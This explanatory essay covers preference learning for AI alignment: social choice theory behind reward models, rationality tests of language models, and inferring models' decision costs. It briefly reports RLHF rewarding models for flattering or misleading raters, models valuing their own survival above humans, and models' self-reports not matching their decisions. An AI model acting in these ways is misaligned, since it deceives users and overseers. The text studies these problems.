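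Serving a person's initial self can keep them in a life they hate, even though it looks like the safest choice because a system that ignores later preferences seems to have no reason to alter them. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life if he had it. A system that serves his initial preferences would talk him into poetry and keep him there, however unhappy he became.

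Existing methods already make this choice, usually implicitly. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems that maximise total engagement resemble the first row of the table. RLHF resembles the second, because raters judge an answer after reading it, which may reward a language model for flattering or misleading them. Making the system less far-sighted removes some bad incentives but creates others. A short-sighted system may have no reason to convert Bob, because the gain only comes from the third round. But clickbait increases engagement immediately and damages users' trust in the platform later, which only a far-sighted system would take into account.

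It is less clear how much today's systems change people's lasting preferences. In *Constructive Alignment*, Kanwal and Tran (2026) cite an experiment on 689,003 Facebook users in which altering their feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. But Milli and colleagues cite a study that found no significant effect of Facebook's and Instagram's ranking algorithms on hostility between political camps over periods of up to three months. Neither study involved an assistant that remembers its user and talks with her for years.

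Recent proposals add information or constraints that a reward function leaves out. Edelman and colleagues want AI systems to use "thick models of value", which represent why someone cares about something and how that connects to their other values. Such a model might record that a user opens a site to keep up with friends because she wants close friendships, so an hour of compulsive scrolling would not count as success. It could also help distinguish a change of mind she would endorse on reflection from one produced by pressure or manipulation. Edelman and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is still mostly theoretical, with few implementations.

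Kanwal and Tran accept that AI systems will influence preferences and propose limits on that influence. They criticise the last rule in Carroll and colleagues' table as too conservative, since inaction always satisfies it. Their system would maximise an estimate of the person's well-being, subject to several conditions. One caps the total conflict over time between her immediate wants, goals, identity and values. Another requires that, at the end of the period, she not strongly regret the path she took. Others concern the accuracy of her beliefs and protection from manipulation. The proposal is a mathematical sketch without an experiment, and somebody would have to choose how much conflict or regret to allow.

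The regret condition has the same weakness as judging by the final self, because a converted Bob would look back and approve. So the condition against manipulation would have to protect him, and it needs a standard for manipulation that does not depend on what Bob ends up thinking.

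## Combining the preferences of many people

Even if an observer knew exactly what each person wanted, a system that serves many people would still have to decide what to do when they disagree. Economists call this the problem of social choice. Developers also face it when they train one reward model on thousands of raters' comparisons. But *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) points out that the usual method treats disagreement as noise around a shared opinion.

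### Arrow's theorem

Suppose three people rank three answers from a language model:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | A | B | C |
| Ben | B | C | A |
| Cleo | C | A | B |

Suppose three people each rank options A, B and C. Two of them prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. Majority voting therefore produces a circle, although each person's own ranking is consistent. The Marquis de Condorcet described this paradox in the eighteenth century.

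In 1951 Kenneth Arrow proved that the difficulty is not specific to majority voting. He considered rules that take everyone's ranking of three or more options and return one complete and transitive ranking for the group. He set four conditions:

- Unrestricted domain: the rule works for every possible combination of individual rankings.
- Pareto: if everyone strictly prefers x to y, the group ranks x above y.
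- Independence of irrelevant alternatives: the group's ranking of x and y depends only on how each person ranks x and y.
- Non-dictatorship: there is nobody whose strict preferences always become the group's.

No rule satisfies all four conditions for a finite group of two or more people. Arrow's independence condition concerns how a group's ranking is built, unlike the logit rule's condition of the same name, which concerns the odds of a choice.

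One way to avoid majority cycles is to restrict the preferences voters can have. If answers differ only in length, and everyone prefers answers closer to her own ideal length, an odd number of voters with no ties will never produce a cycle. But answers usually differ in many ways at once. Another way is to use more information than rankings, which record that Ana prefers A to B but not how much it matters to her.

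### Harsanyi's theorem and comparisons between people

John Harsanyi took this second route in 1955. He assumed that each person's preferences over lotteries satisfy the expected utility axioms, that the group's preferences do too, and that the group is indifferent between two lotteries whenever everyone in it is. He proved that the group's utility must then be a weighted sum of individual utilities, plus a constant:

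W = w₁u₁ + w₂u₂ + … + wₙuₙ.

The indifference condition means that W depends only on people's utilities. A fifty-fifty gamble between two outcomes has a utility for each person, and a value of W, halfway between those of the two outcomes, so W has to be linear in the utilities, with a weight for each person. If the group also prefers any change that benefits someone and harms nobody, the weights can all be positive. *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues, 2026) uses the theorem to justify evaluating AI systems by weighted sums.

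In 1967, the economist Peter Diamond objected to requiring groups to satisfy the expected utility axioms. Suppose one kidney is available for two equally needy patients. If W is the same whoever gets it, the axioms imply that tossing a coin is no better than giving it to one of them outright, yet many people think the coin toss is fairer. Defenders of the axioms can treat unfairness as part of the outcome, but the same kind of redescription made expected utility hard to test against the Allais paradox.

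The theorem also doesn't determine the weights. Suppose Ana's utility is 1 for A and 0 for B, while Ben's is 0 for A and 1 for B. With equal weights, the two answers tie. If we rescale Ben's utility to run from 0 to 4, B wins, although Ben would still make the same choices among lotteries. To choose the weights, someone has to judge how much Ben's gain matters compared with Ana's loss. Amartya Sen showed in 1970 that Arrow's impossibility remains even with cardinal utilities if they can't be compared between people.

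The logit rule measures each person's utility relative to the noise in her own choices, so it can't compare utilities between people. If Ben picks B 98% of the time and Ana picks A 73% of the time, Ben may care four times as much as Ana, or they may care equally and his choices may be a quarter as noisy. An observer could instead assign a utility of 1 to each person's best option and 0 to the worst, but that assumes everyone has the same amount at stake. People do make such comparisons, as when a parent decides which child needs help more, but they rely on moral judgement and on evidence other than choices.

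### Pooled training as a voting rule

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical AI assistant that advises students on applying to college. Its developers ask users whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most users come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the assistant mention the grant less. This slightly benefits most users but seriously harms the students who need the money.

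Suppose that 70% of raters prefer answer A, which leaves out the grant, by 1 unit of utility, and 30% prefer answer B, which explains it, by 4 units. If the units are comparable between people, average utility is higher for B by 0.3 × 4 − 0.7 × 1 = 0.5 units.

Under the logit rule, the larger group picks A in σ(1) = 73.1% of comparisons and the smaller group picks it in σ(−4) = 1.8%. Overall, A wins

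0.7 × 0.731 + 0.3 × 0.018 = 51.7%

of comparisons. A single reward fitted to the pooled data therefore ranks A first, by log(0.517/0.483), or about 0.07.

The smaller group's strong preference has little effect because its members already pick B almost every time. If everyone's choices were ten times as noisy, A would win only 48.8% of comparisons and the fitted reward would rank B first. With no noise, A would win 70%. More careful raters can therefore make the result worse, because their choices reveal less about how strongly they feel.

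Training can also magnify a small lead. If the starting model gives A and B equally often, the RLHF formula makes the trained system give A about two-thirds of the time when β is 0.1 and 97% of the time when β is 0.02.

### The Borda count

With more than two answers, pooled training follows a voting rule named after the eighteenth-century French mathematician Jean-Charles de Borda. An answer's Borda score is the share of raters who prefer it to another answer, averaged over all the other answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues proved that the fitted rewards rank answers by this score if developers have unlimited data, sample every pair equally often and allow each answer any reward. Halpern and colleagues trace the identity behind this result to the mathematician Ernst Zermelo, whose work long predates RLHF.

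The proof is short. Write P(y beats z) for the share of raters who prefer y to z. At the best fit, a small change in r(y) cannot improve the predictions, which requires

average over z of σ(r(y) − r(z)) = average over z of P(y beats z).

Here z runs over all the answers, and comparing an answer with itself counts as a tie. The right-hand side is the Borda score, up to a rescaling that doesn't affect the order. The left-hand side is the same increasing function of r(y) for every answer, so a higher Borda score means a higher reward.

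The Borda count violates Arrow's independence condition. Suppose three of five raters prefer A to B. The developers then add B′, a paraphrase of B that everyone finds slightly worse than the original:

| | Against A | Against B | Against B′ | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| B | 40% | – | 100% | 70% |
| B′ | 40% | 0% | – | 20% |

B replaces A in first place once the paraphrase is added, though no rater changed their mind about the two. When raters pick one favourite from a list, near copies split the vote, but in pairwise comparisons they can help the answer they resemble. This matters in practice because language models produce many paraphrases of the same answer. According to Halpern and colleagues, many developers replace individual judgements with the majority's choice for each pair. The fitted reward then follows the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by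 how many others they beat in a majority vote. A would rank first under this rule because it beats both versions of B.

Raters can exploit the Borda count too. Suppose everyone thinks the third answer is the worst. If all the raters answer honestly, A wins with an average of 80% to B's 70%. But the two raters who prefer B can make B win by ranking the third answer above A, which lowers A's average to 60%.

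### What comparisons can say about average utility

Siththaranjan and colleagues also proved that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from pooled comparisons, however many there are. In their model, raters always pick the answer they prefer. A minority that prefers B by 4 units therefore produces the same data as one that prefers it by 1, although the average favours B in the first case and A in the second.

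If raters follow the logit rule, the noise in their choices contains some information about how strong their preferences are. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) worked out how much this can help if everyone's noise is the same size and utilities lie between 0 and 1. They measure a method by its distortion, the highest achievable average utility divided by the average utility the method achieves in the worst case. Suppose each user supplies one comparison and would pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 in 99.3% of comparisons. Then every method has a distortion of at least 2.5, so none can guarantee more than about 39% of the highest achievable average utility.

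Nash learning, which looks for a system that no rival could beat more than half the time, essentially achieves this limit. When choices are very sensitive to utility, RLHF's worst case is at least about twice as bad. If training may move the system only so far, RLHF's worst case can grow exponentially with that sensitivity. Nash learning is not always better outside these worst cases. With only A and B to choose from, it would also give everyone A, because A wins 51.7% of comparisons.

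### When a unanimous preference loses

Under the Borda count, an answer that every rater prefers to another always ranks above it. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, showed that this guarantee can fail when the reward has a restricted form, as it must if it is to score new answers. They studied linear rewards, which are weighted sums of an answer's features, and tested two axioms:

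- Pareto optimality: if every rater prefers x to y, x gets the higher reward.
- Pairwise majority consistency: if the majority's verdicts on all pairs form a ranking that a linear reward can produce, the fitted reward produces it.

They proved that fitting a linear reward with the Bradley–Terry rule, or with any of a broad family of similar methods, can violate both. A small example in the spirit of their proof has four answers:

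| Answer | Words | Politeness score |
|---|---|---|
| Long | 300 | 100 |
| Medium | 200 | 100 |
| Short | 100 | 0 |
| Revised short | 99 | 1 |

In one example, two-thirds of the raters gain 1 unit of utility from each extra word and 2 from each point of politeness, while the others care only about brevity. Every rater prefers an answer revised to be one word shorter and one point more polite. But if every rater compares every pair of answers without noise, the best linear fit to their choices gives a reward of about 0.33 for each 100 words and 0.21 for each 100 points of politeness, so the revision lowers the reward.

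The unanimous comparison has little influence on the weights because the two short answers are so similar that any moderate weights would give them similar scores. The weights depend mostly on the other comparisons, where the answers differ far more and the raters disagree.

Ge and colleagues propose a voting rule that satisfies both axioms. It fills the ranking from the top. For each position, it considers the answers that a linear reward could place there without overriding a unanimous preference, and chooses the one that beats the most other answers by majority vote. In this example, it returns the larger group's full ranking.

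Later work suggests the problem is not specific to linear rewards. Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, prove that a learned reward can also contradict unanimous preferences when it is a polynomial of any fixed degree or a small neural network. They also find that choosing the comparisons differently can partly fix this. If the comparisons evenly cover every direction in which answers can differ, and the two answers are the same distance apart in every pair, a linear reward respects unanimous preferences under suitable assumptions, though it can still contradict a consistent majority. In the example, covering the missing directions would mean comparing answers that trade many words for much more politeness.

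Thousands of raters rarely all agree, so Pareto optimality has limited practical importance. Hollender and Kraiczy think it matters more when the "voters" are a few written principles, such as helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model should then not favour an answer that is both less helpful and more harmful than another.

In *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment*, Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) point out an incorrect value in Ge and colleagues' proof but say the proof can be fixed to give the same result. They enforce the axioms by adding a separate correction to each answer's linear reward and keeping the total correction as small as possible. New answers have no correction, so a second version of the method also penalises mistakes the linear part makes on its own. On a dataset that recorded individual raters' preferences, that linear part violated the axioms 16.12%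 less often than an ordinary linear Bradley–Terry fit.

### Remedies for disagreement

The proposed remedies would treat the 70/30 case very differently:

| Approach | What users get | What developers need |
|---|---|---|
| Pool comparisons and choose the highest reward | A | The winner of each comparison |
| Use majority voting or Nash learning | A | The winner of each comparison |
| Follow a randomly drawn rater | A 52% of the time | The winner of each comparison |
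| Maximise average utility | B | Strengths of preference that are comparable between people |
| Maximise the worse-off group's utility | A 80% of the time | Each group's reward, on a common scale with a common zero |
| Personalise | The answer each user prefers | Each user's own preferences |

Explicit voting rules make aggregation easier to inspect, but rules that use only majority verdicts still ignore how strongly people hold their preferences. Developers can account for that strength by fitting separate rewards to different groups and deciding how to weigh them. MaxMin-RLHF, which Souradip Chakraborty and colleagues proposed in 2024, maximises the utility of the worst-off group.

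Suppose each group's less preferred answer is worth 0 to it. If the system gives A with probability q, the larger group gets q on average and the smaller group gets 4(1 − q). The lower average is highest at q = 0.8, where both groups get 0.8. The smaller group gets its preferred answer only a fifth of the time because that answer is worth 4 to it, while A is worth 1 to the larger group. If we add 1 to both of the smaller group's scores, its choices stay the same, but the system should now always give A to make the lower average as high as possible. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that only an affine combination of individual rewards, meaning a weighted sum plus a constant, avoids this kind of ambiguity, though a weighted sum still needs a common unit.

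Developers often don't know which group a rater belongs to. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore trained models that predict a distribution of rewards for each answer, so that a wide spread would signal disagreement. In their training data, some raters had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness, with no labels showing which. They tested the models on jailbreaks, prompts designed to get a harmful answer out of a chatbot. An ordinary reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one in 25.1% of cases. A distributional model that scored each answer by the bottom 1% of its distribution did so in 13.4%, but was slightly less accurate on helpfulness (66.2%, compared with 68.2% for the ordinary model).

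The improvement came from the caution, since the same distributional model did worse than the ordinary one (32.1%) when it used its average reward. Such caution gives a small group something close to a veto, which is attractive when the group objects to a dangerous answer but less so when it merely dislikes a useful one. The experiment tested reward models rather than finished chatbots, and it combined two sets of instructions rather than the values of different communities.

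Wojtowicz and colleagues show that pooled training can amount to following randomly drawn raters. They assume that utilities are linear in known features and that users ask the same mix of questions as in the training data. A system that answers according to the fitted odds then gives each person the same average utility as one that draws a random rater for each question and follows her choice. If raters choose without noise, nobody can gain by misreporting her preferences. Raters can still manipulate the Borda count when a developer pushes the system towards the highest-scoring answer instead of keeping the fitted odds.

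A system that follows randomly chosen raters can lose almost all the achievable average utility when a few people care a great deal and most slightly prefer the opposite, as with the Pell Grant. Wojtowicz and colleagues found only limited losses in four sets of real choices, about kidney allocation, food donations, trolley problems and answers from language models. But some of the 2,387 people in the language-model dataset did worse than if the system had chosen answers at random. This happened under RLHF, under a lottery among raters, and even when the system maximised average utility.

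They propose maximising average utility subject to a floor on each person's utility. This amounts to giving extra weight to anyone who would otherwise fall below the floor. In the 70/30 case, if nobody may do worse than with a coin toss, the coin toss is the only option left. With many questions, people can lose on some and gain on others. In the language-model data, higher floors reduced average utility, and a few people accounted for most of the reduction. But these results depend on a doubtful comparison between people. The researchers fitted each person's utilities to her own choices with the logit rule, so someone who chose more consistently would appear to care more.

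Personalisation avoids much of the problem when an answer affects only the person who asked for it. A student who needs a Pell Grant can read about it without taking anything from a student who doesn't. But the system has to learn each user's preferences from much less data, and training a separate model for everyone would be expensive. In *Asymptotic Universal Alignment*, Cai and Zheng (2026) suggest a cheaper alternative: one model offers several answers and the user picks. They compare this model with any rival that gives a single answer, and prove that the best possible guarantee with k answers is a k/(k + 1) chance that a random user will find at least one of them as good as the rival's. That is 50% for one answer, 67% for two and 90% for nine.

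This requires a model trained to give varied answers. RLHF and Nash learning can both converge on the majority's favourite, in which case asking again produces the same answer. The method also works only if users can recognise which answer suits them, and a student who has never heard of the Pell Grant may not. It does not help with decisions that affect several people at once, since two patients cannot both receive the same kidney.

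## Testing whether an AI chooses consistently

An AI agent that books flights or negotiates prices makes many choices that its user never specified. If it chooses according to a stable ranking, she can use some of its choices to predict others, and object if she disagrees. If it prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, a trader could take her money by charging the agent for one swap after another. Economists can look for such cycles with the tests they developed for shoppers.

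In Andrews's procedure, the tester first gives the language model a role, such as a parent buying groceries, and keeps it fixed, because a parent and a professional gambler can't be expected to rank options the same way. She then generates budgets at random prices, asks the model to spend each one, and scores the answers with the CCEI. She should also describe the same budget in several ways and count it as a violation if a change of wording or order leads the model to make contradictory choices.

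A language model is in some ways easier to test than a person. It can answer thousands of questions cheaply, and the tester can start a new conversation for each one, so its preferences cannot drift during the session. But it may recognise the test from its training text, like the economists who recognised the snack experiment.

### Dividing 100 points

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Emergence of Economic Rationality of GPT*, tested GPT-3.5 Turbo, the OpenAI model that then powered ChatGPT. They told it to act as a human decision maker and pick what it liked most. It then divided 100 points between two goods 25 times, at different prices. They ran each set of 25 choices a hundred times for each of four pairs of goods, and gave the same tasks to 347 Americans. The average CCEIs were:

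| The two goods | People | GPT-3.5 | GPT-3.5, prices reworded | GPT-3.5, picking from 11 bundles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Money in two equally likely events | 0.980 | 0.998 | 0.901 | 0.843 |
| Money today and in a month | 0.985 | 0.997 | 0.884 | 0.908 |
| Money for oneself and for a stranger | 0.967 | 0.997 | 0.698 | 0.871 |
| Meat and tomatoes | 0.963 | 0.999 | 0.894 | 0.780 |

With the original wording, GPT-3.5 was more consistent than people in every case. Random choices would be unlikely to produce this result, since 99.9% of simulated random choosers violated GARP. But Andrews points out that the experiment used only two goods and fairly few budgets, so a test with more of both might find more violations.

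The high scores may also have come from a simple rule. Chen and colleagues estimated a utility function for each of the four pairs of goods, and all four of GPT-3.5's are close to √a + √b, where a and b are the amounts of the two goods. Someone with this utility function divides her points in proportion to the exchange rates. If a point buys 0.6 units of one good and 0.4 of the other, she spends 60 points on the first and 40 on the second. GPT-3.5 could have produced nearly the same choices by copying the proportions of the numbers in the prompt, whether they referred to tomatoes or to a stranger's income. The utility functions estimated for people varied much more from one pair of goods to another. When dividing money with a stranger, for instance, people gave their own payment a weight of 0.735.

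The results with reworded prices fit this suspicion. The original prompt gave prices as "1 point = X units", and the new one gave them as "Y points = 1 unit". The budgets were the same, but the model's scores fell sharply. They also fell when it had to pick from a list of 11 bundles on the budget line. People also became less consistent, but the drop was smaller. Chen and colleagues suggest that in an unfamiliar format the model falls back on phrases that are common in its training text, such as "fifty-fifty" or "all or nothing".

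The model's scores changed little when researchers added randomness to its answers or told it to act as a child, an elderly person or a college graduate. But according to Andrews, Wen found in 2025 that asking a model to act as a specialist, such as an economist or a biotechnology expert, substantially reduced its compliance with GARP. Assigning a role may therefore change a model's consistency as well as its preferences. Andrews also reports that Seror extended GARP tests to moral choices in 2024 and found that models differed in what they chose.

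### Reading utilities from the output rule

A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It first computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It then draws a token at random, with probability

P(i) = exp(uᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(uⱼ/τ),

where uᵢ is the logit of token i and τ, the temperature, is a number that the operator sets. Buchanan and Foster (2026), in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models*, prove that this is exactly a random utility model. The logits are the utilities, and the temperature is the size of the noise, so halving the temperature has the same effect as halving the noise in Ana's choices.

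An economist has to estimate Ana's utilities from her choices, and can't separate the scale of the utilities from the amount of noise in the choices. With an open-weight model, whose developer has published its parameters, anyone can read the logits directly and know the noise exactly.

This doesn't prove that the model has preferences in any richer sense. The same formula governs its choice between "the" and "a", and some set of logits will fit any list of positive probabilities. Within a single prompt, the logits can't rank options in a circle, because they are numbers. An observer can tell whether they reflect a stable ranking only by comparing the model's answers to different prompts.

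Buchanan and Foster did this with investment portfolios. Each prompt gave the expected return and standard deviation of two portfolios, and the model replied with a single letter. They tested seven open-weight models and five proprietary ones, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. For the proprietary models, they mostly had to estimate probabilities from repeated answers. They scored each model on six properties, with 1 as a perfect score:

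| Property | What it requires | Range of scores |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | The model answers with a letter on the menu | 0.758–1 |
| Reflexivity | Two identical portfolios are equally likely | 0–0.836 |
| Monotonicity | A portfolio with a higher return and less risk is more likely | 1 |
| Transitivity | Choices among three portfolios do not form a circle | 0.857–1 |
| Continuity | On the way from a worse portfolio to a better one, the model passes through indifference | 1 |
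| Independence of irrelevant alternatives | Adding a portfolio worse than both leaves their odds unchanged | 0.122–0.920 |

The models chose clearly better portfolios and rarely made circular choices, but most favoured one position on the menu. For Qwen3 14B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, being listed first added about 1.4 logits on average to a portfolio's lead. A portfolio that was better by 1 logit would lead by 2.4 when listed first but trail by 0.4 when listed second, so the model would usually pick whichever came first. Buchanan and Foster corrected for this by presenting every menu in both orders and taking half the difference between the first-listed portfolio's leads. In this example, that gives (2.4 − 0.4)/2 = 1, the better portfolio's true advantage.

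They argue that position bias between identical portfolios has no economic consequence, since the user gets the same thing either way. But their appendix shows that the bias also affects other choices. In the seven open-weight models, position alone never decided the choice when one portfolio had both a higher return and lower risk. It decided 14% of choices when one portfolio had the higher return and the other had the lower risk, and 42% when the fitted utility function rated the two as equal. The bias therefore has the most influence when the right choice depends on the user's preferences.

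The scores for independence are harder to compare between models because they depend on the size of the logits. Gemma 4, from Google, scored 0.122, which corresponds to a useless third option changing the odds between the other two by a factor of about 15. Llama 3.1 8B, from Meta, scored 0.920, which corresponds to a change of about 17%. But Gemma's logits respond to expected returns nearly forty times as strongly as Llama's do, so Llama's higher score partly reflects its weak response to all the options.

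### Which risks the models would take

To measure attitudes to risk, Buchanan and Foster fitted the utility function

V = μ − β(μ² + σ²),

where μ is the expected return, σ is the standard deviation, both in per cent, and a positive β means aversion to risk. All twelve models had a positive β, ranging from about 0.003 to 0.011. Suppose one portfolio returns 6% on average with a standard deviation of 10%, and another returns 12% with a standard deviation of 35%. GPT-4o, with a β of 0.007, values them at 5.0 and 2.4 and takes the safe one. GPT-4o mini, with a β of 0.004, values them at 5.5 and 6.5 and takes the risky one. A user who left the choice to an assistant could get a different portfolio depending on which of OpenAI's two models it ran on.

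She could also get a different portfolio if the assistant phrased the question differently. When Buchanan and Foster listed the same figures in a compact format, the β of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 0.0091 to 0.00015, which is close to indifference to risk. Most of the other open-weight models changed much less. A risk attitude that depends this much on formatting is a poor basis for predicting how an agent will invest someone's savings.

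The models gave all of these answers without reasoning first. When four of the smaller models had to explain their reasoning before answering, position affected the choices of all four more strongly, even relative to the weight they gave to returns. However, Andrews, Tak and colleagues (2026) found widespread violations of the von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, but substantially fewer in models that spent more tokens on reasoning.

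### Whether more capable models are more coherent

Portfolio choices test only a narrow part of what a model values. In *Utility Engineering* (2025), Mantas Mazeika and colleagues had language models choose between two described outcomes at a time. The 510 outcomes covered 30 categories, including religion, global politics and the model's own power and survival. They reported that larger and more capable models had more coherent preferences, which were mostly transitive and which a utility function could represent. They also reported values that few people would endorse; in some cases, a model valued itself above humans.

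In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajavi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) object that a utility function fitted to a fixed set of choices may not predict new ones. Suppose a model is offered a new concert hall or a treaty that protects a rare bird in one country, and it chooses the treaty. It should also choose a treaty that protects the bird everywhere over the concert hall. If it chooses the hall instead, and it ranks the worldwide treaty above the one-country treaty, its preferences form a circle.

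They took outcomes from Mazeika's set and wrote three weaker and three stronger versions of each, which gave them 100 usable ladders of seven steps. They paired each step with 30 other statements, 20 times each, and reversed the order in half of the trials. A model passed a comparison if its rate of choosing the ladder's statement never fell as the statement became stronger.

When the models had to choose between two steps of the same ladder, they picked the stronger one 97% of the time. But against other statements they passed only 59.5% of comparisons on average. Scores did not rise steadily with size in OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family:

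| Version of GPT-5.4 | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Nano (smallest) | 25% | 58% |
| Mini | 54% | 74% |
| Standard (largest) | 41% | 59% |

The far smaller Llama 3.1 8B scored 60%, slightly more than the standard GPT-5.4 with reasoning. Reasoning raised the score of every version of GPT-5.4 but lowered GLM-4.5's from 80% to 71%. Ajavi and colleagues acknowledge that the size comparison is hard to interpret, because developers often train small models to imitate large ones.

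The pass rate is also an imperfect measure of coherence. A model fails a comparison if there is a single small dip anywhere on the ladder, but passes if it rejects all seven versions every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest pass rate, 80%, but its choices changed little from one step to the next. Only 58% of its comparisons showed a statistically significant trend, compared with 82% for Llama, so it probably passed some comparisons because its choices didn't depend on how strong the statement was. Opus 4.6 had also written the ladders, although people revised some of them and another model checked them all.

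The two studies conflict less than they seem to. In the ladder experiment, a statement's strength helped predict choices the researchers had held back, on about 95% of ladders. A model can therefore behave roughly as if it had a utility function, as Mazeika and colleagues found, and still contradict itself in many comparisons. The claim that coherence grows with capability is more doubtful, at least for models as capable as these.

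Ajavi and colleagues suspect that the model responds to the wording of each question separately, and that these responses don't form a single ranking. This is still a conjecture, but the effects of reworded prices and menu positions make it plausible. Forced choices could add to the problem, because a model with no preference between two statements still has to name one, and the wording may then determine which.

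The models did worst on religion and personal freedom, where pass rates averaged around 40%, and best on life and species. Ajavi and colleagues suggest that people disagree more about religion and freedom, and that the models are reproducing the contradictions in their training text.

### Training a model to be consistent

Andrews proposes using violations of the axioms as a penalty in training. The developer generates choice problems, lets the model answer, and adjusts it to make the violations smaller. She needs no human ratings and no correct answers. He suggests three penalties:

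- For probabilities, the most that a bettor with £1 to stake could be sure of winning from the model. If it puts the chances of rain and of no rain at 60% each, the penalty is 10p.
- For purchases, 1 minus the CCEI.
- For choices under uncertainty, 1 minus a similar index, E, which counts one payoff as larger than another only if it is still larger after multiplying by E.

The third penalty is 4/9 for the shopper whose rain and dry tokens fitted no single belief. She bought 9 dry tokens and 5 rain tokens in the afternoon, and at an E of 5/9 the 9 no longer count as more than the 5, so the contradiction disappears. Andrews knew of no study that had tested language models for subjective expected utility in this way.

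Buchanan and Foster tried something close to this on a small scale. They trained Llama 3.1 8B to follow a utility function with a β of 0.0045, and on new menus they measured a β of 0.00456. Training only on the target utilities gave a score of 0.59 for independence of irrelevant alternatives. When they added penalties for position bias, circular preferences and sensitivity to a useless third option, the score rose to 0.80. But transitivity fell from 0.999 to 0.958, so reducing one kind of inconsistency can increase another. They measured these gains only on portfolio menus, so the model may still be inconsistent in other choices, such as which groceries to buy.

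A penalty for inconsistency could also make a model worse at representing its users. The annotator who picked B over A, C over B and A over C had circular preferences. An assistant that predicts each of her choices correctly will reproduce that circularity, and penalizing those predictions would teach it to misrepresent her. Nash learning from human feedback allows for circular preferences in people's judgements. A system trained this way would not necessarily choose inconsistently when spending its own budget, so a developer could apply the penalty to those spending choices and not to its predictions of other people's choices.

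A low penalty also doesn't mean that the model has learned to weigh its options. Crude spending rules can pass GARP too, and training might well produce one of them before anything more sophisticated.

Consistency does not make a model's aims good, so Andrews wants the penalties to supplement human feedback and other training signals. If a model already ranked its own survival above people's lives, training it to be consistent would not change that ranking and could make the model act on it more reliably.

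## Finding out whose preferences an AI's choices serve

An AI agent can choose consistently but not as its user would, and the user may not notice from the results. In *The Delegation Blind Spot*, Gupta (2026) describes two customers who ask their agents to book a hotel. One wants quiet and the other wants to be near a meeting, but at current prices the same hotel is best for both. If the agents had the two customers' preferences swapped, each would still book the best hotel for its customer. The error would show only when new prices or a new hotel made the customers' best choices differ.

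A tester therefore has to work out which preferences would produce the agent's choices and compare those preferences with the user's. *XChoice* (Qi, Huang and colleagues, 2026) fits the same decision model to people's choices and to a language model's, then compares the weights that the people and the language model give to different factors.

### Recovering the costs behind a diagnosis

Like a doctor's decision to treat, a language model's diagnosis depends on the probability it assigns to the disease and how it weighs the possible errors. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) collects evidence on both. The model reads a description of a patient and reports the probability of a condition. Separately, it reads the same description and either gives a diagnosis or defers by saying that it can't decide.

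Let p be the reported probability, M the cost of missing a case, F the cost of a false alarm and D the cost of deferring. The expected costs are then:

- (1 − p)F for diagnosing the condition
- pM for ruling it out
- D for deferring

Suppose a false alarm costs F = 1, a missed case costs M = 4 and deferring costs D = 0.5. A model that minimises expected cost will rule the condition out when its probability p is below 0.125, diagnose it when p is above 0.5, and defer in between. An observer who knew only these two thresholds could infer the relative costs. At 0.5, deferring and diagnosing have the same expected cost, so D is half of F. At 0.125, deferring and ruling out have the same expected cost, so D is an eighth of M, which makes M four times F.

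Real decisions don't switch so sharply, so Yamin and colleagues use the logit rule and find the costs that make the model's decisions most probable. The scale of the costs is not identified, as with any logit model, but the ratios M/F and D/F are.

They used four sets of cases. The ones on structural heart disease came from heart recordings at Columbia University Medical Center, and the ones on diabetes from American public health data. For childhood fever and infant crying, they used probability models that clinicians had specified. They tested OpenAI's GPT-5 at its high and minimal reasoning settings, DeepSeek-R1, and Meta's Llama 4 Scout. They also asked each model what costs it would use. The table gives the share of decisions that match what each set of costs implies:

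| Model | Costs the model reported | Costs recovered from its decisions | Recovered costs, with the true probability in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 24% | 82% | 90% |
| GPT-5, high reasoning | 58% | 75% | 99% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 55% | 61% | 91% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 41% | 73% | 99% |

The models' reports were a poor guide to their decisions. When GPT-5 used minimal reasoning, its reported costs matched its decisions less than a third of the time, which is worse than picking one of the three actions at random. All four models tended to overstate how much weight they give missed cases relative to false alarms. Asking about a specific patient instead of the condition in general helped little.

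This comparison favors the recovered costs, because Yamin and colleagues fitted them to the same decisions that the score uses. A high score can also be easy to get when a model defers almost every time, as some models did in some settings. The best fit then gives deferral a cost near zero and predicts it almost everywhere, but the decisions reveal little about how the model weighs the two kinds of error. GPT-5's diabetes decisions with minimal reasoning may be an example, since the recovered costs matched 98.6% of them and the reported costs matched none.

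The method assumes that the probability the model reports is close to the one it acts on, but small errors have little effect. When the researchers added random noise that moved the probabilities by about 10% on average, the recovered ratios typically changed by 2.5% or less. A more serious problem is that the costs depend on the prompt. When the prompt included a probability, the models deferred less, as if deferring had become more costly, even when the number was the model's own earlier estimate. Someone who maximises expected utility should not choose differently when reminded of what she already believes.

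### Asking a model to adopt the user's costs

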